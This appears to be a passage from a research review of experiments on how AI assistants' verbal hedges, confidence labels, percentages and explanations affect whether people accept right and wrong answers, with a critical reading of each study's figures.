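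Participants' own accounts fit this explanation. People in the first-person group said they relied on the assistant for 57% of hedged answers and 73% of unhedged ones, and did their own internet search for 34% and 23% respectively. The impersonal group reported a similar shift away from the assistant, though its increase in searching wasn't significant. That group did spend longer on hedged answers, 2.2 minutes compared with 1.8 for unhedged ones. When asked to describe what they had done, 13 people wrote that the assistant's uncertainty led them to search for themselves, and 11 wrote that it led them to turn to the links.

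The click records are less encouraging, because people opened the links no more often when an answer was hedged. Across the three AI groups, people said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One participant said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

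Some of the wrong answers could also be caught by reading them carefully. The assistant denied that Benadryl contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, a nasal spray, and then explained that Benadryl's ingredient is an antihistamine and Rhinocort's is a steroid. When asked whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill, the assistant replied that the condition is a "serious" one. A hedge that only slows people down will help more with errors like these than with a wrong date in an otherwise correct paragraph.

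Another difficulty is that the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with the hedge, so the hedged answers also lacked a plain verdict. The hedged answer about Ocella never says that the side effect is common, so a participant could have answered "no" without meaning to disagree with it. Part of the apparent effect of hedging may come from the missing "Yes" or "No".

In a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) tested whether hedges make people check sources. They gave six adults quiz questions with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer came with a link to a source that either supported it or was irrelevant. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. Hedging lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% when the source was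 irrelevant, and from 63% to 57% when it supported the answer.

The jump in checking is far larger than anything in the medical experiment, perhaps because participants were in a laboratory with a "View Source" button and weren't allowed to search elsewhere. But a pilot with six people can't establish much, and its tables are hard to reconcile. Taken at face value, they imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted almost every answer whose source was irrelevant but only about 62% of those whose source matched, though they had little way of telling the two apart. Sohn and colleagues also report acceptance by whether the source matched, not by whether the answer was right, so their figures don't measure overreliance.

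### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The medical experiment provides only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Only first-person hedges differed significantly from plain answers, but when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy.

For individual answers, the pattern even seems to reverse. An impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer it was attached to by about 14 points, from 84.7% to 70.9%. A first-person hedge lowered it by about 6 points, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and that drop was not significant.

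The difference seems to come from how people treated the answers without hedges. The impersonal and plain-answer groups both accepted 67% of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, while the first-person group accepted 56%. "I'm not sure" on some answers apparently made people warier of the assistant's other answers too, whereas "It's not clear" mostly affected the answer it introduced. Kim and colleagues didn't test for this spillover, and the estimates have wide margins of error, so it remains a hypothesis for a larger experiment to test.

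Participants' explanations of the hedges make this plausible. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the assistant's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (52% versus 41%). People who blame the assistant rather than the question have a reason to doubt its next answer too.

Being wary of all an assistant's answers is useful when it rarely hedges the wrong ones. If its hedges were well placed, the same wariness would be a drawback, because users would doubt unhedged answers that they had good reason to accept.

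First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the assistant. On a five-point scale of willingness to depend on it, the first-person group averaged 2.9, the plain-answer group 3.3 and the impersonal group 3.4. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers". The groups hardly differed in their combined ratings of its competence, honesty and good intentions.

The assistant was wrong half the time, so it made sense that people wanted to use it less. But an accurate assistant that hedged half its answers might drive people away for no good reason. A company that wants to keep its users has a motive to choose the impersonal wording or not to hedge at all.

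### Experiments with different results

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game of guessing which words a clue refers to. A language model helped them, expressing low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when the model expressed medium uncertainty, regardless of how accurate it was.

This conflicts with the medical experiment less than it first appears to. Xu and colleagues compared phrases expressing different degrees of uncertainty, from "I'm sure that" to more doubtful ones, while Kim and colleagues compared "I'm not sure" with a flat statement. The tasks also differ. A Codenames clue is open to interpretation, and a player who sees a hedge has no source to check for the answer.

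Medium uncertainty did best at every level of accuracy. This is awkward, because a well-calibrated assistant should sound surer when it is usually right than when it is usually wrong. If people prefer a moderate tone regardless of accuracy, their trust and satisfaction are poor guides to how much an assistant should hedge. The sample was also smaller than in the medical experiment, and success at a guessing game may not carry over to questions of fact.

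Nguyen and Do (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found no benefit from hedging. They asked Vietnamese university students one multiple-choice question about an English text. In two of the groups, an assistant recommended the same wrong option, assertively to 49 students and hesitantly to 30. Among students who read the assertive version, 45% chose the right answer, compared with 30% of those who read the hesitant one. The assistant's wrong option was chosen by 35% of the assertive group and 40% of the hesitant group. Neither difference was significant.

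With groups this small, the margin of error on accuracy runs from about 36 points worse with hedging to about 7 points better. Even a 7-point gain would be smaller than the 15-point gain on wrong answers in the medical experiment, so the small sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Using a single question is the greater weakness, because one persuasive wrong explanation could produce the whole result. Hedges may also help less when people can't easily look up the answer. Nguyen and Do suggest that the hesitant tone may have made the assistant seem humble and therefore more credible, but their figures don't show that it persuaded more people.

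The medical experiment also included only English speakers in one country, and hedges may not have the same effect in other languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They saw only the opening of an AI's reply below each question, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up.

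The same people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese readers discount hedges because Japanese speakers use them so routinely. The models also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to express its certainty, 59% of its phrases in Japanese were weak ones like "I think", compared with 4% in English.

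Because each person answered in both languages, differences between groups of people can't explain the result, as they could if the study had compared Japanese readers with American ones. But participants relied more on confident phrases in Japanese too, 79% of the time against 66% in English, so they may have been readier to rely on the AI in Japanese whatever phrase it used. They also never saw a complete answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted a wrong one. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to assume that an English hedge translated word for word will make readers equally cautious.

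## Hedges matched to the model's own confidence: two experiments

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so their medical experiment couldn't show how much people gain when hedges carry information about which answers are wrong. Two other experiments tested this more directly. One matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. The other first put hedges on answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, then placed the same hedges based on the model's own uncertainty.

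### What models know and what readers infer

Steyvers and colleagues first measured how much of a model's uncertainty people pick up from explanations written in its default style. For this, 122 of their 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

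For the exam questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other letters. For the trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability the model gave to "true".

Internal confidence separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers of the default explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. They also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. Among people who read GPT-3.5's explanations, there was no good evidence that those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did better than the rest (AUCs of 0.60 and 0.58).

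So the models' probabilities contained information about their errors that their prose left out. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes, which they did not test. One is that companies train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer detailed, convincing explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it.

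Asking a model how sure it is recovers only part of the missing information. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in their review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, that confidence taken from token probabilities has consistently separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence that models state in words.

### Three strengths of hedge at three lengths

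For the other 179 participants, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the explanations. They prompted each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

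That made nine versions of each explanation. Each participant saw one version per question, and the researchers balanced the versions so that each appeared about equally often. A confident explanation was therefore no more likely when the model's internal confidence was high than when it was low.

Readers followed the wording. For all three models, they gave the lowest estimates to "not sure" answers and the highest to "sure" ones. The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording depended on the model's internal confidence, *p*, according to this rule:

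$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{“not sure”} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{“somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{“sure”} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.60 should use "not sure", one at 0.70 "somewhat sure" and one at 0.90 "sure". The researchers kept only the estimates from participants who happened to have seen the wording the rule would choose.

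| Model | AUC: internal confidence | AUC: readers, default | AUC: readers, matched | ECE: internal confidence | ECE: readers, default | ECE: readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Matched wording closed one third to two thirds of the AUC gap between readers and models. It also reduced readers' calibration error in all three cases. Readers of GPT-4o mini's matched explanations had a smaller calibration error than the model itself.

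These gains are probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data they used to measure the gains. To check how much this mattered, they tried every pair of thresholds. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all pairs was 0.65 and the average ECE was 0.20. Both are still better than the default explanations' scores, but the improvement is only a little over half of that shown in the table.

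Some improvement was also almost inevitable. A reader who ignored everything except the hedge, and always answered 40% for "not sure", 60% for "somewhat sure" and 80% for "sure", would have an AUC of about 0.5 across all the explanations, because the wording was unrelated to accuracy. After the filtering, her estimates would rise and fall with the model's internal confidence, so she would score well without understanding any of the explanations. The experiment does show that readers heed hedges strongly enough to pick up a good part of the model's information.

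Steyvers and colleagues did not train a model, although UC Irvine's announcement (2025) described the results as evidence that developers can train assistants to help users gauge uncertainty. None of the participants used an assistant whose hedges followed its confidence. People who did might learn to take the hedges more seriously, or they might equally get tired of them.

Another complication is that the prompts for "not sure" explanations required the model to say why it was unsure, so readers saw reasons for doubt as well as a hedge. In an example about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer but then said the carts might move in different directions after sticking together. One of its short explanations ended by endorsing a different answer.

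A further experiment with 81 people reduces this concern. The researchers asked each model to rewrite its default explanations in a less or more confident tone. After the same filtering, readers' AUCs were 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2, similar to the earlier results.

Better judgements of the model did not lead to better answers, as the first section described. When participants overruled the model on exam questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The researchers also chose questions covering all levels of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. On a wider sample of trivia, GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time, so there would be fewer errors for hedges to help people catch.

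### Longer explanations raise confidence without exposing errors

Readers also gave the highest estimates after long explanations, lower ones after short explanations, and the lowest after a single sentence with no reasons. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the data favoured no real difference between the two by about four to one.

The gap between a short explanation and a bare sentence could come from the explanation's reasons rather than its length. But the presence of reasons can't explain the gap between short and long explanations, since both gave them. Steyvers and colleagues think people read superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

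A larger experiment found a similar effect for explanations in general. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual yes/no and either/or questions with help from an assistant that was right half the time. When the assistant gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with the wrong answers started higher because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

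Participants rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from about 70% to 28%.

Contradictions in explanations did help people reject wrong answers. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. One wrong answer, for example, claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Links to sources, without an explanation, raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%.

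An assistant could also argue against its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them, with AI answers that were right half the time. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. When each answer came with an argument supporting it, people accepted 74% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones. When each came with arguments for and against it, they accepted 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones.

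Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't quite support this. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, the same 21-point gap as with two-sided arguments. Each group also had only 25 people, so the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted could be due to chance. The idea is still worth testing with more people, because a specific reason for doubt gives readers something to check.

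An assistant that hedges should keep doubtful answers short, because several paragraphs of fluent justification can undo some of the caution that "I'm not sure" produces in readers.

### A puzzle with look-alike pieces

The second experiment on hedging developed from a puzzle game. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people played the game with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, by text chat. One partner, the Helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to place the right ones using the Helper's descriptions.

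Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's board. When the Helper couldn't, the partners asked fewer questions and corrected each other less, though Poelitz and colleagues had expected them to do more of both to compensate. The AI often failed to clarify even when its partner asked it to. When one person asked whether a piece was in the right place, the AI replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next instruction.

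*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (September 2026), by the same researchers, uses recordings of some of these games, in which a human Helper instructed the AI without seeing its board. The AI often confirmed a move by repeating the Helper's own words. Suppose the Helper asks for "the pink spiral piece", and the AI has two, one turning clockwise and the other anticlockwise. "I've placed the pink spiral piece" would be true of either, so the Helper couldn't tell if the AI had chosen the wrong one.

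The 210 participants, all in the United Kingdom, took the Helper's point of view. They read a recorded conversation up to one of the AI's messages, then rated how likely the AI was to have placed the right piece and how confident it sounded. Then they chose to proceed, undo the move, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. Proceeding counted as accepting the placement. The AI had placed the right piece only about 36% of the time.

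Chance decided which of five groups each participant joined:

- **Default message:** participants saw the AI's original message.
- **Description:** the message also described precisely which piece the AI had placed.
- **Description and hedges on known errors:** the researchers added a hedge to about half of the wrong placements and to none of the right ones.
- **Description and self-chosen hedges:** the same hedge appeared wherever the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold.
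- **Visible board:** participants saw the original message and the AI's board.

| Group | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Gap (points) | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 85.5 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 85.7 |
| Description and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 58.5 |
| Description and self-chosen hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 56.6 |
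| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 83.3 |

With the default message, participants could not tell which placements were wrong. They accepted right and wrong ones equally often, and their ratings had an AUC of 0.50.

### What the description did and what the hedge did

The best text-only messages cut the share of wrong placements that people accepted from 78% to 36%. The description alone lowered the share to 57%, and the hedges lowered it by about another 21 points, so the hedges account for about half of the drop.

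The description worked by letting participants compare the piece on the board with the one they had in mind, and it didn't make the AI sound any less confident. The hedge worked by making the AI sound much less sure, and it gave participants no new information about the piece.

The evidence is also firmer for the description than for the hedges. The description clearly widened the gap between right and wrong placements, both in how often people accepted them and in how likely people thought they were to be right. Adding the hedges reduced acceptance of wrong placements, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the further improvement in people's ratings was not significant.

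The hedges appeared on only half of the errors. Acceptance fell most on those errors, but it also fell on the unhedged ones, from 51% with the description alone to 37%. Seeing some hedges may have prompted people to compare descriptions more carefully throughout, much as "I'm not sure" seemed to make people warier of unhedged medical answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

People who saw descriptions with well-placed hedges did about as well as people who could see the board, and no measure of their decisions differed significantly between the two groups. But no real assistant could place hedges this way, because it would have to identify which of its answers were wrong, and it could then correct them instead.

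Participants also preferred the default message, which served them worst. They rated the interaction's smoothness at 4.1 out of 5 with that message, 3.3 with hedges on known errors and 3.0 with the visible board.

### When the model chose where to hedge

To place hedges without knowing the right answers, the researchers needed a measure of the model's uncertainty. In a separate request, they asked GPT-4.1 to give each of the 24 pieces a probability of being the one that the Helper meant. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread:

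$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i \ln p_i$$

*H* is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one piece and ln *n* when it divides the probability equally among *n* pieces. The researchers added a hedge whenever *H* exceeded 1.34, roughly the value for an even split among four pieces. They chose this threshold so that hedges would be about as common as errors were across all the recorded games.

Self-chosen hedges did worse than the description alone. They reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 7 points but of right ones by 18, so the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 21.5 points to 10. Participants were especially reluctant to accept right placements that carried a hedge, as the previous section described. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong placements that carried no hedge, 62% compared with 56%, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

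*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* concludes that self-chosen hedges can do more harm than good. The figures point that way, but none of the differences between self-chosen hedges and the description alone was statistically significant. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that self-chosen hedges were worse than hedges on known errors. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong placements was 27 points smaller with self-chosen hedges.

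The comparison between those two groups is the most informative in the experiment because only the placement of the hedges differed. The wording was the same, and both sets of hedges made the AI sound about equally unsure, with average ratings of 57 and 59. People responded to both sets, but whether this helped them depended on where the hedges appeared.

The self-chosen hedges were only slightly better than random hedges at marking wrong placements. Of the placements that received a hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. Across the recorded games, entropy separated GPT-4.1's wrong placements from its right ones with an AUC of only 0.55.

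This also explains why the puzzle experiment seems to disagree with the one by Steyvers and colleagues, in which matching hedges to internal confidence helped. Their models' confidence had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers heeded hedges in both experiments, but the hedges carried much information only in the Steyvers experiment. The puzzle result is therefore a warning about weak uncertainty estimates, not proof that self-chosen hedges must fail.

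The low accuracy of the AI matters as well. The acceptance rates imply the following numbers of good decisions (right placements accepted or wrong ones rejected) out of 100:

| Group | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Default message | 43 |
| Description | 56 |
| Description and hedges on known errors | 67 |
| Description and self-chosen hedges | 54 |
| Visible board | 68 |

Someone who rejected every placement would make 64 good decisions, more than most of these groups made. General suspicion helps on a test with so many errors, but self-chosen hedges still did slightly worse than the description alone. If people kept accepting placements at the same rates, self-chosen hedges would beat the description only for an AI that was right less than about 27% of the time.

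Participants also judged recordings, so their choices had no consequences. In a live game, someone who doubted a placement could ask about it and get an answer, which might make a misplaced hedge less harmful.

### Confident mistakes and unasked questions

To find out why the model's uncertainty was such a poor guide, the researchers replayed the recorded instructions to GPT-4.1 and two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and varied what made the task hard.

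When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, from a full description to "Place the next piece", all three models made more errors and appropriately spread their probabilities more widely. But when the researchers kept the instructions the same and added look-alike pieces, errors rose sharply while the entropy of those probabilities hardly changed.

When the pieces were shown as images, adding look-alikes to the board changed the model's top choice in 38% of cases. In 79% of those changes, the new choice was a look-alike, compared with the 15% expected by chance. The model was almost as confident in the wrong piece as it had been in the right one, rather than dividing its confidence between them. A rule that hedges when the model is unsure therefore cannot catch this kind of error.

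A different measure of confidence might do only slightly better. The probability that GPT-4.1 gave to the piece it placed had an AUC of 0.65 across all 554 scored placements. On the harder early games that the researchers used for the experiment with people, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. Entropy worked better for GPT-5.5, with an AUC of 0.66, but the researchers didn't test hedges based on it with people.

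An uncertain assistant can also ask a question instead of hedging, such as "Do you mean the clockwise or the anticlockwise spiral?", to resolve the ambiguity before making a mistake. The models seldom did this. When they saw images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. When they read descriptions of the pieces instead, the rates were 1.6%, 23.8% and 8.8%, respectively. When the models asked, they almost always named the piece that confused them.

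When GPT-5 saw images, its questions were reasonably well aimed. It asked about 22% of the instructions that had led to a wrong placement in the original game, and 11% of those that had led to a right one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to detect this pattern. GPT-5.5 is the newest of the three but asked less often than GPT-5, so the problem had not disappeared with newer models by the spring of 2026.

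### Whether people learn to correct a misleading signal

Participants in both experiments judged each answer without finding out whether it was right. People who use an assistant for months might learn that its hedges mean little, or that its "not sure" answers are usually right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn such patterns, using percentages instead of hedges.

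Two hundred people watched 50 brief animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. Participants learned immediately after each judgement whether they were right.

Some participants saw an overconfident AI, which was more likely to be wrong than right when it reported 60% or 70% confidence. They judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds, barely better than guessing, and 87% of the time in the last ten. Participants with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%. Both groups ended up doing about as well as participants whose AI had neither bias.

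A fourth group had an AI that was more often right when it reported low confidence. The group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never learned to interpret the AI's confidence, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People start out assuming that higher confidence means a better answer, and many find that assumption hard to give up.

So users may be able to correct for an assistant that always sounds too sure or too doubtful if they find out when it was wrong, which they often don't outside an experiment. The AI's confidence in these tests was also so informative that someone who used it perfectly would have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Experience can teach people to reinterpret a biased signal only to the extent that the signal contains useful information. If hedges are as poorly placed as GPT-4.1's, users could at most learn to ignore them.

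## Percentages, labels and wording compared in one chatbot experiment

Li and Steyvers showed people percentages and Kim and colleagues showed them hedges, but neither experiment tried both. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) added percentages, labels and cautious wording to the same chatbot answers and showed them to 5,151 American adults.

### One screenshot per person

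The participants came from the polling company YouGov's online panel, and all used AI tools at least once a month. Each saw one phone screenshot of a question and the chatbot's reply. The topic, whether the reply was right, and how it was displayed varied at random. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

The questions were how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, and what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The wrong replies said to water the plant every day, multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing by it, and gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

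| Display | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | Reply alone | (no such version) |
| Label | "High" label under the reply | "Low" label under the reply |
| Bubble | The same label in a more prominent chat bubble | The same label in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Sources | Source icons alone | (no such version) |
| Sources and wording | Icons, plus a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" | Icons, plus a warning that few sources give the same advice |

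The label, the bubble and the wording are all style signals. The wording always appeared with source icons and described whether the sources agreed, so the experiment didn't test a plain "I'm not sure". One low-confidence reply warned of possible "disagreement in the math world" over Newton's second law, even though the law is well established.

About 4,100 participants saw some kind of confidence cue. High and low cues appeared on right and wrong replies alike, so the cues, much like the random hedges in the medical experiment, did not help identify wrong replies.

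Participants viewed the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, then rated the reply's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They also rated their overall impression and whether the chatbot gave them enough information to judge its accuracy. Then they learned whether the reply was right and rated their trust and overall impression again.

### Small effects on first impressions

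People who saw a high-confidence cue rated the reply's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence cue. Neither the average rating nor the gap between high and low differed significantly across the four ways of showing confidence, so an explicit "30%" had no detectably stronger effect than a "low" label.

People rated the accuracy of right replies at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. A cue unrelated to whether a reply was right changed their ratings by about as much. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the gap between right and wrong replies would correspond to an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

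The researchers found no sign that the cues affected right and wrong replies differently. On that basis, we estimate that putting a high-confidence cue on every right reply and a low-confidence cue on every wrong one would have widened the gap between them from about 0.15 to about 0.30 points, which is still small on a five-point scale.

Replies with percentages drew the lowest initial trust. Trust was significantly higher for replies with labels or source icons, but the gap between percentages and labels was only 0.13 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from the percentage group and one from the label group, the person who saw a label would be more trusting about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Trust in replies with percentages was not significantly lower than trust in replies with no indicator.

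Before participants knew whether the reply was right, the type of display explained about 0.3% of the variation in trust. Once they knew, it had no significant effect, while the reply's correctness explained almost half of the variation. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the reply was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right.

Warren and colleagues also report that people lost more trust after a confident wrong reply than after a doubtful right one, and suggest that chatbots should lean towards caution. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because learning that a reply was wrong lowers trust whatever cue came with it. Averaged over right and wrong replies, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence cue and 0.41 points after a low-confidence one. Some of that difference may arise because trust that starts higher has further to fall.

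The researchers also suggest that confidence cues had less influence on medical replies, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level. Participants did rate the medical reply as less accurate than the other two. Because the experiment used only one question per topic, it cannot show whether people were reacting to medicine in general or to this question about labetalol.

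### Why lower trust doesn't make percentages worse

The experiment measured how displays influence ratings. Participants didn't have to accept or reject a reply, look anything up or choose an answer, so the results can't show which display leads to better decisions. Warren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that participants may have paid less attention to the cues because nothing depended on them.

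Low average trust would count against percentages only if people were withdrawing trust from right replies, and an average can't show that.

The average for percentages also combines people who saw 85% with people who saw 30%. A 30% chance of being right is a reason not to trust the reply, and anyone who took it seriously would have lowered the average. The displays with no confidence cue gave people no such reason.

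High trust in labels isn't by itself a reason to use them. If people trust a "low" label more than "30%" when both stand for the same confidence, the label may be too vague to make them cautious.

### What "85% confident" means to people

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. They showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with confidence indicators such as "85%" and "30%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Suppose a reply contains 20 facts and the chatbot marks it "85% confident". The interviewees' interpretations would lead to quite different conclusions:

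- There is an 85% chance that the reply is right.
- About 17 of the 20 facts are right, and three are wrong.
- About 85% of the reply comes from the source it cites, whether or not that source is right.
- The chatbot has already checked its answer and is satisfied with it.

Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview. The most dangerous interpretation is that the chatbot has already checked, because people then treat a warning as a reason not to look further. One woman said that a very confident chatbot must have "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to.

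Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had arrived at them. One participant said he would want the figure to be 100% for a question about his own health. Someone who expects that will be disappointed by an honest 85%, which may be one reason participants trusted percentages less in the experiment.

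The eight young people's interpretations show that a percentage can be precise and still ambiguous, but the sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is. Researchers studying phrases such as "likely" ask what number people attach to them, whereas these participants had the number but didn't know what it measured. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what the score represents. A sentence such as "There is an 85% chance that this answer is right" would do this.

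### People want to know but seldom ask

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident. The figure was 77% for legal questions, 72% for financial ones and 59% for everyday ones such as recipes.

Yet asking a chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were among the least common ways of checking answers. People were more likely to search online, read the chatbot's sources, or see what others had said about the topic. Nearly everyone checked sometimes, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did.

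The survey didn't cover why so few people request a confidence rating. They may not know they can, or they may doubt the chatbot's rating is useful. Either way, if an assistant reveals its uncertainty only on request, most users won't learn how uncertain it is.

### Numbers and words when people have to decide

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same chatbot answers with either a percentage or a verbal hedge and then counted how many right and wrong answers they accepted. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured whether people agreed with answers and checked them, but it compared displays that ranged from marking single words to rating the whole answer.

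The closest comparison of numbers with words did not involve AI. In *Words or Numbers? How Framing Uncertainties Affects Risk Assessment and Decision-Making* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025), 200 people in the UK put a price on lottery tickets that paid 200 pence if they won and nothing if they lost. Of these participants, 51 saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and 149 saw it as an IPCC phrase, such as "likely".

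Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than their price. This gave people a reason to be honest, because asking too much could mean missing a good offer, and asking too little could mean selling for less than the ticket was worth to them.

A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth 150 pence on average. People who saw "75%" asked for 154 pence, while those who saw "likely" asked for 140. Some of the second group may have taken "likely" to mean less than 75%, so Bodenberger and Thommes also compared people who saw the number only with similar people who understood "likely" roughly as intended. In that comparison, "likely" lowered the asking price by 23 pence. "About as likely as not" lowered it by 14 pence compared with "50%". The differences for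 the other three phrases were not significant.

Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a known risk to an unknown one. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 75% still can't be sure the writer meant that. If the same happens with chatbots, people would value a good answer less when it came with "this is probably right" than with "75%", even if they took the phrase to mean 75%. Using words instead of percentages would then increase underreliance on answers that are likely to be right.

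The evidence for this is weak, though. Before the matching, no difference in price was significant at the usual 5% level. The matching kept only 61 of the 149 people who saw "likely", and relied on the meanings they gave after setting their prices. People also asked for about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which is worth 2 pence on average, so many may not have understood the task. A higher price also wasn't always better. At 50%, people who saw the number asked for 120 pence for a ticket worth 100 on average, while those who saw the phrase asked for 109.

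There is better evidence that verbal labels affect decisions about AI advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. They believed the suggestions came from an AI, and 10 of the 20 were right.

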